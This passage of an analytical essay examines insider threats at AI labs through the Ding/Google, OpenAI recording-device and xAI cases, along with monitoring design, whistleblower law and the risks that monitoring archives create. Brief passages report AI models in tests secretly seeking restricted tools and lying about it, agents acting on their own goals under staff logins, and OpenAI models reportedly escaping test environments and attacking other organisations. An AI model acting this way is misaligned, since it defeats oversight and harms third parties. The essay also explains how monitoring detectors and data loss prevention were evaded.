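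The code does not distinguish between basic and sophisticated insiders. A company that left out everyone with access to the weights would struggle to argue that it had covered insider threats, although the code gives it some freedom to decide what protection is appropriate. Anthropic says it uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its own policy, so the footnote does not show what it does to comply.

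California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". This explicitly covers insiders, but the law does not specify any controls or a minimum level of protection. A company with weak protection could comply by describing it honestly in its published framework.

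The law's duty to report incidents is also limited: a developer has to tell the state about stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury. The duty does not apply if an employee copies the weights to a competitor and nobody is hurt. Neither law requires a company to read its employees' messages, and a company could meet most of the requirements on weights with access controls and transfer logs.

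### Why algorithmic insight is harder to protect

Two years after its report on weights, RAND applied the same method to algorithmic insight. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways an attacker could obtain it and propose five levels of protection. Weights are one set of files, which a company can store in one place and measure as they leave. An insight may be in code, documents, messages, experimental systems and several people's memories at once, so the company has no single boundary at which to measure it.

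Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend compartmentalisation, dividing up knowledge so that few people know a complete secret. The lower levels mostly extend ordinary security practice. At level 3, a company formally classifies its secrets, separates the teams and networks that work on them, and adds controls against insiders. Levels 4 and 5 could involve isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might need government support and years of preparation.

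Compartmentalisation reduces how much a company needs to monitor messages for leaked methods, because people cannot reveal what they never learned. It also hinders research, since people who cannot see each other's work may repeat it or miss an error. Anthropic has begun to accept some of these drawbacks. Until July 2026, it promised complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees and gives other cleared staff a version with some details removed, partly because it has grown and considers some of the information too sensitive to share so widely. RAND leaves each company to decide which insights are valuable enough to justify such restrictions.

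## What detected the known cases

Large transfers are the easiest sign of theft to measure, but they did not expose anyone in the best-known court cases over secrets at AI companies. Linwei Ding copied documents about Google's supercomputers, an OpenAI engineer allegedly hid a recording device in a meeting room, and xAI accused a former engineer of taking confidential files before joining OpenAI. None of these cases is publicly known to involve model weights. A jury convicted Ding, but the accusations in the other two cases are unproven.

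### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains AI models. The job gave him access to confidential documents about Google's chips, network hardware, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding uploaded such material to a personal cloud account at intervals from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages.

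Google had data loss prevention software on its network, but Ding copied text and screenshots from the original files into notes on his work laptop and uploaded the notes instead of the files. Matt Linton of Google's security team testified that the copying removed details the software relied on, such as the author's identifier and the original folder, according to The Wire China (2026), whose reporter attended the trial.

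The theft would have been hard to catch with other kinds of detector too. Even at 1 MB a page, a high estimate, 14,000 pages come to 14 GB over nearly a year, and an egress limit of 50 GB a day would have allowed all of it in a single day. Facade, Google's own detector, could easily have missed him because his job entitled him to read most of what he took.

The logs were also far too large for anyone to read. Google's security staff said at the trial, according to The Wire China, that the company's systems recorded about 3 trillion data points a day on employees' activity, and that the software tracking uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day. That adds up to about 2 billion upload and download events over the 346 days between Ding's first and last uploads to that account. If each document counted as one event, Ding's made up roughly one in 1.7 million. But he uploaded them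 in batches, with 129 files on the first day and nearly 600 within about two months. A rule that simply counted each person's uploads to personal accounts might therefore have caught him, though it would also have flagged anyone backing up family photographs.

#### The first alert

Google first became suspicious in early December 2023, a year and a half after the first upload, when Ding sent 66 files to a second personal account. Some of the files contained information about Google employees, and security staff suspected that he was planning to leave and recruit colleagues. On 8 December Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, questioned Ding by video. Ding said he had kept the files as evidence of his work and denied having another job, although he was by then running a start-up in China. He signed a statement that he had deleted all copies of Google's confidential information, and Fuller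 closed the case.

The alert was correct, but the inquiry failed. The test of Facade assumed that an analyst would recognise an attacker on sight, but Fuller did not recognise Ding as one. Google already had logs of the earlier uploads, so a search for everything Ding had sent to personal accounts would have contradicted his story without anyone reading a private message. Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer later that month, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

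Google missed a second clue that week. Its security system was supposed to raise an alert when an employee's badge and login appeared in different places, but Google did not flag the mismatch when an intern scanned Ding's badge at the California office on 4, 6 and 8 December. Ding was in China and had asked the intern to do it. The intern testified that it was not uncommon for staff to scan badges for one another after the company began requiring office attendance. If so, a working alert would also have flagged many people who were merely avoiding the office.

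#### The outside tip

On 24 November 2023, Ding pitched his start-up to investors in Beijing. On or about 29 December, 587 days after his first upload, somebody outside Google told the company about the presentation. Google suspended his access within an hour, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The next morning, his laptop's logs recorded him deleting thousands of files about half an hour before Google locked the machine. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to take a one-way flight to Beijing.

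Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence intelligence official, called the work of Google's insider-threat staff "horrific". That fairly describes the closed inquiry, but the old logs made it possible to reconstruct the theft quickly once somebody looked. If Google had deleted transfer logs after 12 months, it would have lost its records of the first seven months of uploads, which included nearly half of the documents. If it had deleted them after 31 days, it would have had records of only the December files.

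#### Messages as evidence

Prosecutors showed the jury Ding's conversations on the Chinese messaging app WeChat, going back to August 2020. Reading them at the time might have helped Google, though probably no more than counting uploads would have. The early messages were about finding a job in China, which is lawful and something many employees would hide from their employer. In an August 2022 exchange that pointed directly to the documents, the chairman of a Chinese start-up asked about Google's internal library and Ding answered, "I know it completely." By then he had uploaded nearly 600 documents, and the transfers were in Google's logs.

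#### Verdict and sentence

Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 over more than 500 confidential files, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*. In January 2026 the jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft would do so. The FBI called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

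In August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence and let the theft counts stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria thought the evidence suggested only that Ding had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day short of a year in prison. The sentence also included nearly $190,000 in restitution, a $2,500 fine and two years of supervised release (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing.

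Ding's lawyers had argued that he took the notes to remember his own work, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he passed them to anybody. MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026) reported that his lawyers also said the jury found 97 of the 112 alleged trade secrets unproven. A transfer log can show that 1,255 documents left the company, but not how many contained what a court would recognise as a trade secret.

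### The recording device at OpenAI

On or about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a small audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). On 9 October the authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. He faces up to five years in prison on one charge under the Wiretap Act, whose exceptions let US employers monitor their own staff.

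Executives used the room to discuss unreleased research, product plans and dealings with government, so a recorder there could capture algorithmic insights that never passed through a monitored laptop. Nobody has shown that the recorder captured anything. OpenAI and the Justice Department have described its contents as encrypted, but *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) points out that the FBI agent's affidavit says only that they "may have been". After OpenAI copied the memory card, none of the files on it "could be recovered or decrypted".

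Several earlier records became evidence once staff had found the device:

- About six weeks before, Alfozan had allegedly asked an internal OpenAI AI tool which meeting rooms held six or more people and where outside partners usually met.
- Office cameras had filmed him near the room on ten days in September, and for more than four hours on the 28th. No camera covered the inside of the room.
- Between 24 and 30 September, somebody used a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife to get help with building an audio recorder. The complaint does not charge her.

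Before the discovery, the questions and the footage would have looked ordinary. Employees often ask about meeting rooms and walk past them, usually because they have a meeting to arrange. It is not publicly known whether the questions to the internal tool raised an alert. OpenAI had not answered Gioino's inquiry about this when the article appeared.

The prompts to the chatbot were much more revealing, but OpenAI had no right to them as an employer. They came from a relative's private account, which shared identifiers and network addresses with Alfozan's own chatbot account. A monitoring agent on a work laptop would not capture prompts typed at home. Gioino could not establish whether the chatbot was OpenAI's ChatGPT. If it was, OpenAI was both the suspect's employer and the provider of the relative's account. Google was in much the same position with Ding, who kept the stolen files on its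 cloud service. In that case, the FBI obtained a warrant to search the accounts. An AI company that searched its customers' conversations to investigate its own staff would be extending workplace monitoring to people who do not work for it.

OpenAI's response to the discovery was narrower. According to the complaint, it placed a camera in the conference room, which filmed Alfozan checking behind the television on 5 October. The same day, security staff searched a bag he had left in a printer room and found a second recording board. Filming one room for a few days after a listening device is found there is close to the brief covert filming that the European Court of Human Rights accepted in *López Ribalda*.

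OpenAI fired Alfozan (ABC News, *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug*, 2026). A judge first held him without bail as a flight risk, after prosecutors cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). On 24 November a judge granted him $1 million bail, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). His lawyer "looks forward" to defending the case (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026).

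### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had resigned to join OpenAI. According to xAI's complaint, Li copied confidential files from a work laptop to a personal storage system on 25 July, and the company discovered this on 11 August during a routine review of its security software logs. In September 2025 a federal judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order protects the company while the case proceeds and does not decide whether theft occurred.

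If xAI's account is right, its monitoring software revealed the copying after 17 days, far sooner than Google's software exposed Ding. But Li had already left by then, and the files were somewhere the company did not control. The complaint also gives only one side, and a company suing a former employee has a strong reason to present its security as careful.

### Signals across the three cases

In the table, a signal counts as noticed in time if it led somebody to act before the suspect could take the material away or retrieve the recording.

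| Case | Signal | Noticed in time? | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | Uploads to a personal account, May 2022 to May 2023 | No; Google found them after the tip | Main evidence of theft |
| Ding | 66 files sent to a second account, December 2023 | No; Google noticed within six days, but most of the material had already gone | Led to an interview, after which Google closed the case |
| Ding | Badge scans in California while he was in China | No | Evidence of concealment |
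| Ding | Public presentation in Beijing | No; the tip came about five weeks later | Led Google to search the old logs |
| OpenAI | Questions to an internal AI tool | Unknown | Cited in the affidavit |
| OpenAI | Camera footage near the room | Apparently not | Linked the suspect to the room |
| OpenAI | Prompts on an account linked to the suspect's wife | Apparently not | Cited in the affidavit |
| OpenAI | The device itself | Probably, after about two days | Started the investigation |
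| xAI | Logs of files copied from a laptop | No, by xAI's account; 17 days later | Basis of the lawsuit |

In the one probable success, staff found a physical object. In the Ding case, a person outside the company provided the decisive signal. Similarly, colleagues noticed Jack Teixeira's behaviour before any software flagged it. The logs were mainly useful afterwards, for establishing what had happened and when.

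These cases are a poor guide to how thieves usually behave, because the public hears only about thieves who get caught. Suppose 20 careless thieves each have a 50 per cent chance of getting caught and 20 careful ones each have a 5 per cent chance. On average, ten careless thieves and one careful thief would get caught, even though the two groups are the same size. Ding advertised his experience at Google from a stage, and whoever planted the OpenAI recorder left it in a room that other people used every day, but a thief who took neither risk might still be unknown.

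A detected theft also becomes a public case only if the company reports it or sues, and some companies would rather dismiss an employee quietly than explain to investors what went missing. Prosecutors prefer cases they can prove, which favours companies with good logs, so court records probably overstate how often logs exist and how clearly they point to one person. Court records understate how often prevention works, because if an egress limit or a second approver stops an attempt at the outset, there may be no stolen material and nothing to take to court.

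We therefore cannot conclude from these cases that insiders do not steal weights. Insiders may not have tried, access controls may have stopped them, or companies may have missed a theft or kept it quiet, which California's law usually allows. Weights have leaked through people outside the developer. In January 2024, after copies of a Mistral model appeared online, the head of the French company said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. That leak became known because the weights were public, which they would not be if a thief sold them to a single buyer.

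## When the insiders are researchers and the records are secret

AI companies have responded to cases like these partly by hiring people who used to catch spies for the US government. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation of the companies' defences. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and its head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own employees.

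Anthropic's job advert for an *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical & Human Intelligence* offers $245,000 to $305,000 a year to someone who will analyse logs from data loss prevention and behaviour analytics tools, interview employees, and use Anthropic's own model, Claude, to speed up investigations. Experience in counterintelligence, government or defence is an advantage. OpenAI's advert for a *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* seeks someone who will write and tune detection rules for theft and misuse of access, and who can "balance preventative controls with user friction". In 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would invest in insider-threat safeguards for its model weights, and its 2024 advert for an investigator presented the job as part of that commitment.

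A company can hire these people more easily than it can reproduce the conditions they used to work under. Defence programmes rely on closed networks, staff who have consented to monitoring, access that matches each person's job, work regular enough for unusual behaviour to stand out, and a safe way to report wrongdoing.

### Consent

Anthropic's *Employment Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers its US staff, contractors and job applicants, allows the company to monitor "all information created, transmitted, downloaded, received, or stored" in its systems where the law permits. The policy lists browsing and search history, access logs, uploads and downloads. It does not mention keystrokes or screenshots, though its wording is broad enough to cover both, so employees can't tell from the policy whether their screens are recorded.

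The government's warning banners are just as broad, but researchers are less free to refuse monitoring. Someone who turns down a security clearance can look for other work, while a researcher who wants to work on the most capable models has few possible employers, and at least two of the largest are hiring people to investigate insiders.

Foreign researchers have even less freedom to refuse. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the US government approved 219 people for H-1B work visas at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. H-1B holders who lose their jobs can stay in the country for 60 days, and the Trump administration has proposed ending that grace period. Defence programmes seldom face this problem, because a security clearance normally requires US citizenship.

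AI researchers are scarce and very well paid, which gives them more bargaining power than most people with a security clearance. They could use it to negotiate over what the company records, as works councils do in Germany, but a researcher who signs a standard policy on the first day of work has not negotiated anything.

### Closed systems

An AI researcher, unlike a cleared analyst at a classified terminal, typically works on a laptop that is online all day, downloads open-source software and logs in to rented computers in someone else's data centre. Researchers often take the laptop home too. Anthropic's advert asks staff to be in the office at least a quarter of the time, and OpenAI lets its insider-threat engineer work remotely from anywhere in the United States.

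Screen recording on a work laptop used at home captures much more of an employee's private life than it would on a classified network. It may record a video call with a child's teacher, or an end-to-end encrypted conversation on a personal account the employee has linked to the laptop. Banning personal use would reduce this, but people who work at home will break such a ban more often than people at a classified terminal.

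Companies have begun to close off their buildings. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. OpenAI has put up turnstiles and "tented spaces", and separates its private meeting rooms from those for visitors. These measures make it harder to plant a recorder, but they don't affect what a monitored laptop picks up.

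A company could give the people who handle its most sensitive research a second machine with no messaging apps or general web access, and record everything they do on it. The recordings would contain mostly work, as they do on a classified terminal, and the company could monitor the researchers' ordinary laptops much more lightly. The researchers would lose some convenience, since programmers often look things up online.

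### Need-to-know access

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company has kept most of its code in a single repository, and that anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and the workplace chat service Slack. The company replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain model weights.

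As in the Manning and Teixeira cases, such open access makes it hard for monitoring software to recognise when people read documents they do not need for their jobs. At OpenAI, Alfozan allegedly used an AI tool to look up documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and find out who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. An engineer had no obvious need to know this, but the tool was meant for staff to search with.

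AI also makes open access riskier. OpenAI's shared repository was so dense and complicated that a thief might have struggled to find anything valuable in it, but an AI agent can now read that much material and pick out the valuable parts.

Researchers still have good reasons to want open access. In its advert, Anthropic describes itself as "a single cohesive team" that holds frequent research discussions, and a researcher who can read a neighbouring project's code can reuse it or notice a mistake. Restricting access loses some of these benefits, but it reduces the number of people worth monitoring and does not require the company to read anyone's messages. Of the conditions behind the defence programmes, need-to-know access is probably the most useful for an AI company to copy.

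### Predictable work

Many researchers have no usual pattern of activity for behaviour analytics to use as a baseline. One week a researcher may move saved copies of several models between servers to compare them, and the next week write code and move almost nothing.

Suppose a researcher transfers 20, 700, 5, 1,400, 0, 60, 900 and 15 GB in eight successive weeks. A simple detector might raise an alarm when a weekly total exceeds the average by three standard deviations (a measure of how much the totals vary). The average is about 388 GB and the standard deviation about 543 GB, so the alarm level is

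388 + 3 × 543 ≈ 2,016 GB.

The researcher could therefore copy a 2 TB model with a trillion weights in a week when they transferred nothing else, without triggering the detector.

An employee in the payroll office transfers 2, 3, 1, 2, 4, 2, 3 and 3 GB. The average is 2.5 GB, the standard deviation is about 0.9 GB and the alarm level is about 5.3 GB, so backing up 6 GB of family photographs would set off the alarm. The same rule is therefore strictest for this employee, who has no access to the weights.

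These figures are invented, and commercial detectors use more than one measurement. Comparing a researcher with close colleagues helps if their work is similar. When protecting weights, a company can mostly avoid the problem by measuring only what leaves the protected environment.

No such shortcut exists for algorithmic insight, because detecting its theft requires judging what a researcher reads. Researchers ordinarily read about other people's projects to get ideas, and those about to change teams will do so a lot.

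Somebody then has to decide whether an alert is justified. According to Anthropic's advert, the investigator needs no previous experience in AI, although knowledge of the industry's particular risks is welcome. A former counterintelligence officer may be very good at interviewing people but not know whether opening 40 training logs in an evening is unusual. The officer could ask another researcher, but the people best able to answer are usually the suspect's close colleagues, who would then learn about the investigation.

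### AI agents under staff accounts

Researchers increasingly give tasks to AI agents, which may work for hours under the researcher's own login. In April 2025 Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, predicted that AI "virtual employees" would be operating on company networks within a year (Axios' *Anthropic warns fully AI employees are a year away* (2025)). He said companies would risk major security breaches if they failed to rethink how they manage these agents' identities.

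When researchers run AI agents under their own accounts, the volume of activity on an account no longer reveals much about its owner. Suppose a researcher opens 40 files on a normal day, then runs ten agents that each open 200 files an hour for eight hours. The account now shows about 16,000 files opened. If the company keeps an alarm threshold suited to people, the researcher will set it off every day the agents run. If it raises the threshold to allow for agents, a person copying files by hand will never reach it.

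Defence agencies must also attribute every recorded action to a specific user. When an agent shares a researcher's login, the log records the agent's actions under the researcher's name, though the researcher may not have known about them. An unexplained transfer could then be the work of the researcher, someone who hijacked the account, or an agent that misunderstood its task or was pursuing its own goal. Investigators who assume the named person did it will sometimes accuse someone innocent, and a guilty researcher can blame the agent.

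*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* points out that most US government rules on insider threats define an insider as "a person" or as "personnel", so they may not cover AI models. In research tests, models have secretly tried to gain access to restricted tools and have lied about their actions. The memorandum cautions that such tests do not show that models will behave this way in ordinary use. It recommends testing models in conditions similar to those they will work in, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that limit the damage if testing and monitoring both fail.

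A company could give each agent its own account, linked to the employee responsible for it. It could then record everything the agent does while keeping only transfer logs for the employee. That would improve both security and privacy, as long as the employee does not give the agent access to their personal messages. An agent that summarises someone's inbox copies private correspondence into its own records, including mail from people who do not know the agent exists.

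### A safe route for reporting wrongdoing

An employee who discovers wrongdoing at an AI company may have to report it to the people whose decisions they are criticising. Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives in 2026 to warn that security was inadequate, according to a New York Times report also published in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible for the company to release its models on time. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped their testing environments and attacked other organisations. The company says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

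The five people who spoke to Reuters said staff had been taking security concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board since before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, and that some came away convinced management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. An employee who expects a warning to be ignored has more reason to go to a newspaper, even if they don't expect to be punished for giving it.

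California's SB 53 gives some employees a legal route for reporting concerns. *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists what large developers must do: let covered employees report concerns anonymously within the company, update the employee who reported every month on the investigation, and give officers and directors a summary every quarter. According to the bill's digest, published by CalMatters, the employee must believe in good faith that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee who successfully sues over a violation can recover legal fees.

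The Act defines covered employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher on another team who notices a problem may not qualify. That researcher can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which applies to every industry, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. The general law protects people who report a suspected legal violation to a government agency or a superior. But dangerous work on AI is often legal, and neither law protects someone who goes to the press. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomed the internal channel and the duty to remind staff of their rights, but thought the protections fell short overall.

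Monitoring can also defeat the promise of anonymity. Suppose 100 employees are covered and the reporting form is on an internal web page. The company's logs show that the reporter and about ten others opened the page in the hour before the report arrived. The reporter returns to read the first two monthly updates, and each uninvolved employee has a one in ten chance of opening the page in the same hour as any given visit. The expected number of uninvolved employees who match all three visits is

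99 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.1.

The logs would therefore probably identify the reporter, even though nobody has read the report and the update system has worked as lawmakers intended.

The company could have an outside organisation run the form and let staff use it from their own phones. It could also forbid investigators from searching the logs for visitors to the page. The federal rule that bars insider-threat programmes from trying to detect protected disclosures would be a reasonable model, though a written rule works only if somebody checks what investigators search for.

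Worried employees can also resemble likely thieves. The recruiters RAND describes look for staff who think AI is advancing too fast, an opinion that many AI researchers hold openly. Jacob Coxon, for example, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that neither the company nor its competitors were acting responsibly, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026). An investigator who counted such views as evidence would be watching the people most likely to report a safety problem. The views would also hardly help to identify a thief, because thieves are rare and the views are common.

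### Monitoring records as a second target

A thief who wants a secret research method could approach the people who developed it or look for the recordings of their screens. Screen captures and copied files, already sorted by employee and date, may contain source code, training methods and unreleased results.

In April 2025, researchers at the news site Cybernews found more than 21 million screenshots from the employee-monitoring product WorkComposer on the open internet. The company had left them in online storage without encryption or a password, according to Cluley's *21 million employee screenshots leaked in bossware breach blunder* (2025). HR Grapevine's *21 million screenshots of worker activity exposed in employee monitoring platform breach* (2025) reports that they included emails, internal chats, confidential documents, usernames and device details. WorkComposer has since secured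 the storage.

More than 200,000 people at thousands of organisations use WorkComposer, which also logs keystrokes and takes a screenshot every few minutes (TechSpot's *WorkComposer leak exposes 21 million employee screenshots online*). The 21 million images would average about 105 per person, or nearly nine hours of work at one image every five minutes. That is a small part of a year's work, but a single image can reveal a page of code. The employers did not make the mistake that exposed their documents, and they may have had no way to notice it.

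A vendor also has insiders. CrowdStrike, a well-known maker of endpoint detection software, dismissed an employee in October 2025 for sharing pictures of his computer screen with hackers. The hackers said they offered him $25,000 for access to the company's network and received login cookies from him, but that the company caught him before they could use them (The Stack, *CrowdStrike ejects insider*). CrowdStrike said that its systems were "never compromised" and that customers remained protected (Paganini, 2025, *CrowdStrike denies breach after insider sent internal screenshots to hackers*).

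The episode suggests that criminals consider a security vendor's staff worth bribing, and $25,000 is very little compared with the value of a leading AI company's research. The episode is not evidence that customers' monitoring data leaked.

When an AI company divides its secrets into compartments, a central archive of screen recordings can undo that division. Suppose five secret projects each have 20 researchers, and eight analysts can view recordings from all five. Assume also that each person has a 2 per cent chance of being disloyal, which is Nevo's illustrative figure, and that these risks are independent.

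Without the archive, the chance that a given project has at least one disloyal member is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. The chance that all five projects do is 0.33⁵, or about 0.4 per cent. With the archive, a single disloyal analyst can take all five secrets, and the chance that at least one of the eight analysts is disloyal is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15 per cent. The archive therefore makes losing all five secrets nearly 40 times as likely.

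The calculation leaves out the benefit of the recordings, which may deter or catch some of the 100 researchers. A disloyal analyst would also have to find the valuable images among millions of dull ones, though AI has made that easier. If investigators use Claude to analyse logs, as Anthropic's advert expects, a saved record of the session may also contain the same secrets, so it needs equal protection.

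Anthropic's privacy policy lets the company share employees' personal information with vendors for purposes such as data hosting and record keeping, provided the vendors use it only as Anthropic instructs. The policy does not specify whether those vendors hold monitoring records. It also sets no fixed retention period, and lets the company keep personal information "as long as needed" for its purposes or as the law requires or permits.

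### Ways to protect the records

| Remedy | What a leak at the vendor would expose | What one dishonest analyst could take | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting less, such as transfer logs without screens | Names, times, sizes and destinations | The same | Misses a method that someone copies as a short text |
| Short retention | The last few days | The last few days, plus anything the analyst had already copied | Loses the evidence of slow theft |
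| Keys held only by the company | Encrypted files and some metadata | Everything the analyst may decrypt | The vendor cannot analyse the content, and the company has to guard the keys |
| A separate store for each project | One project's records, if the stores share no login | One project's records | A person collecting from several projects is harder to notice |
| Two-person review | Everything, if the vendor can read it | Nothing without a colleague's approval | Investigations take longer, and approval can become automatic |

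Company-held keys would have prevented the WorkComposer exposure, or at least made the images useless to anyone who found them, but they do little against the company's own analysts. Two-person review helps more against analysts. In the example with eight analysts, the chance that at least two are disloyal is about 1 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for at least one, and the two would still have to find each other. But review does not stop an intruder who breaks into the archive directly, since the intruder does not need approval.

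Keeping each project's records in a separate store restores the compartments, because an analyst cleared for one project sees only that project's secrets. But it is worse for the employees' privacy. An analyst assigned to the same 20 people for a year will get to know their habits, and replacing their names with codes will not hide much.

Short retention periods conflict most with detection, since Google needed old logs to reconstruct Ding's theft. A company could keep its transfer logs for two or three years and delete screenshots within days. If it captured 2,000 employees' screens every five minutes, it would hold 5.8 million images by keeping them for 30 working days, but 960,000 by keeping them for five.

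A stricter arrangement would keep recent screenshots encrypted on the laptop, delete them after two days, and upload them only after an alert that two people had reviewed. The company would then have no central archive of ordinary work that someone could steal. It would have to prevent the employee from deleting the screenshots early, and would learn nothing about a theft that raised no alert within those two days.

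Collecting less is the only one of these measures that a later change of policy cannot undo, at least for past activity, because nobody can leak, subpoena or misuse a screenshot that the software never took. Keys, reviewers and separate stores all depend on the company continuing to follow its own rules.

### Whether to adopt defence practice

People who want AI companies to behave more like defence agencies argue that the companies already face the same opponents. Anthropic wrote in its share offering filing that people had sought jobs there "under false identities" and that it expected more to try. It also warned that state-backed groups and competitors could pressure its employees. Researchers who spoke to DiMolfetta and Croxton after the OpenAI arrest called for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information.

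Some of the pressure for tighter security comes from staff. The employees who complained to OpenAI's leaders thought its controls were so lax that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. OpenAI says it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show that the programme is working. In August 2026 an executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of the people who spoke to Reuters.

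The usual objection is that security slows research. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because the competition is so tense. DePue was describing their thinking, and the remark sounds more like a criticism than a defence. An executive might answer that a company that protects its secrets perfectly but falls a year behind has little left worth stealing. Neither side has published measurements of how much particular controls slow research, which would do more to settle the argument than further examples of espionage.

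Security measures could also make recruitment harder. Anthropic warns in its filing that restrictions on the movement of skilled workers could "inhibit our ability to recruit and retain highly qualified employees". The company was writing about immigration policy, but a defence-style clearance with a citizenship requirement would have much the same effect, and would exclude people whom the company has worked hard to bring to the country. Verifying applicants' identities is far less drastic and deals directly with false identities. Continuous recording might also put off researchers who could work anywhere, though I know of no study that has tested this.

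Critics also fear that monitored employees will stop writing candidly about safety. Researchers who suspect a model is dangerous often have to discuss the suspicion with colleagues before it is solid enough to report. If they believe investigators can read those conversations, they may wait until they are certain, or say nothing. That could do an AI company considerable harm, because it relies on its researchers to find faults that outsiders cannot see.

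Much of this dispute arises because "defence practice" covers both restricting who can open a file and recording what people do all day. The OpenAI employees' complaints, as Reuters reported them, were largely about access, not about too little recording. Restricting access slows people down and makes collaboration harder, but it is compatible with private correspondence. Recording everyone's screen hardly slows anybody, which may tempt a company in a hurry, but it intrudes on far more people and creates an archive that a thief would want.

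The case for close recording is strongest for small teams that hold the most valuable secrets and work on separate machines. Members can know exactly what the company records, have no reason to use those machines for private messages, and have access to only one project. Even there, an AI company lacks the outside checks found in government, where an inspector general can examine an insider-threat programme and Congress can question its head. A company's investigators answer to its executives, and an employee's most serious complaint may be about those executives. The company could have an outside auditor review the investigators' searches and report to the board, but the auditor would need access to some of the records and could leak them.
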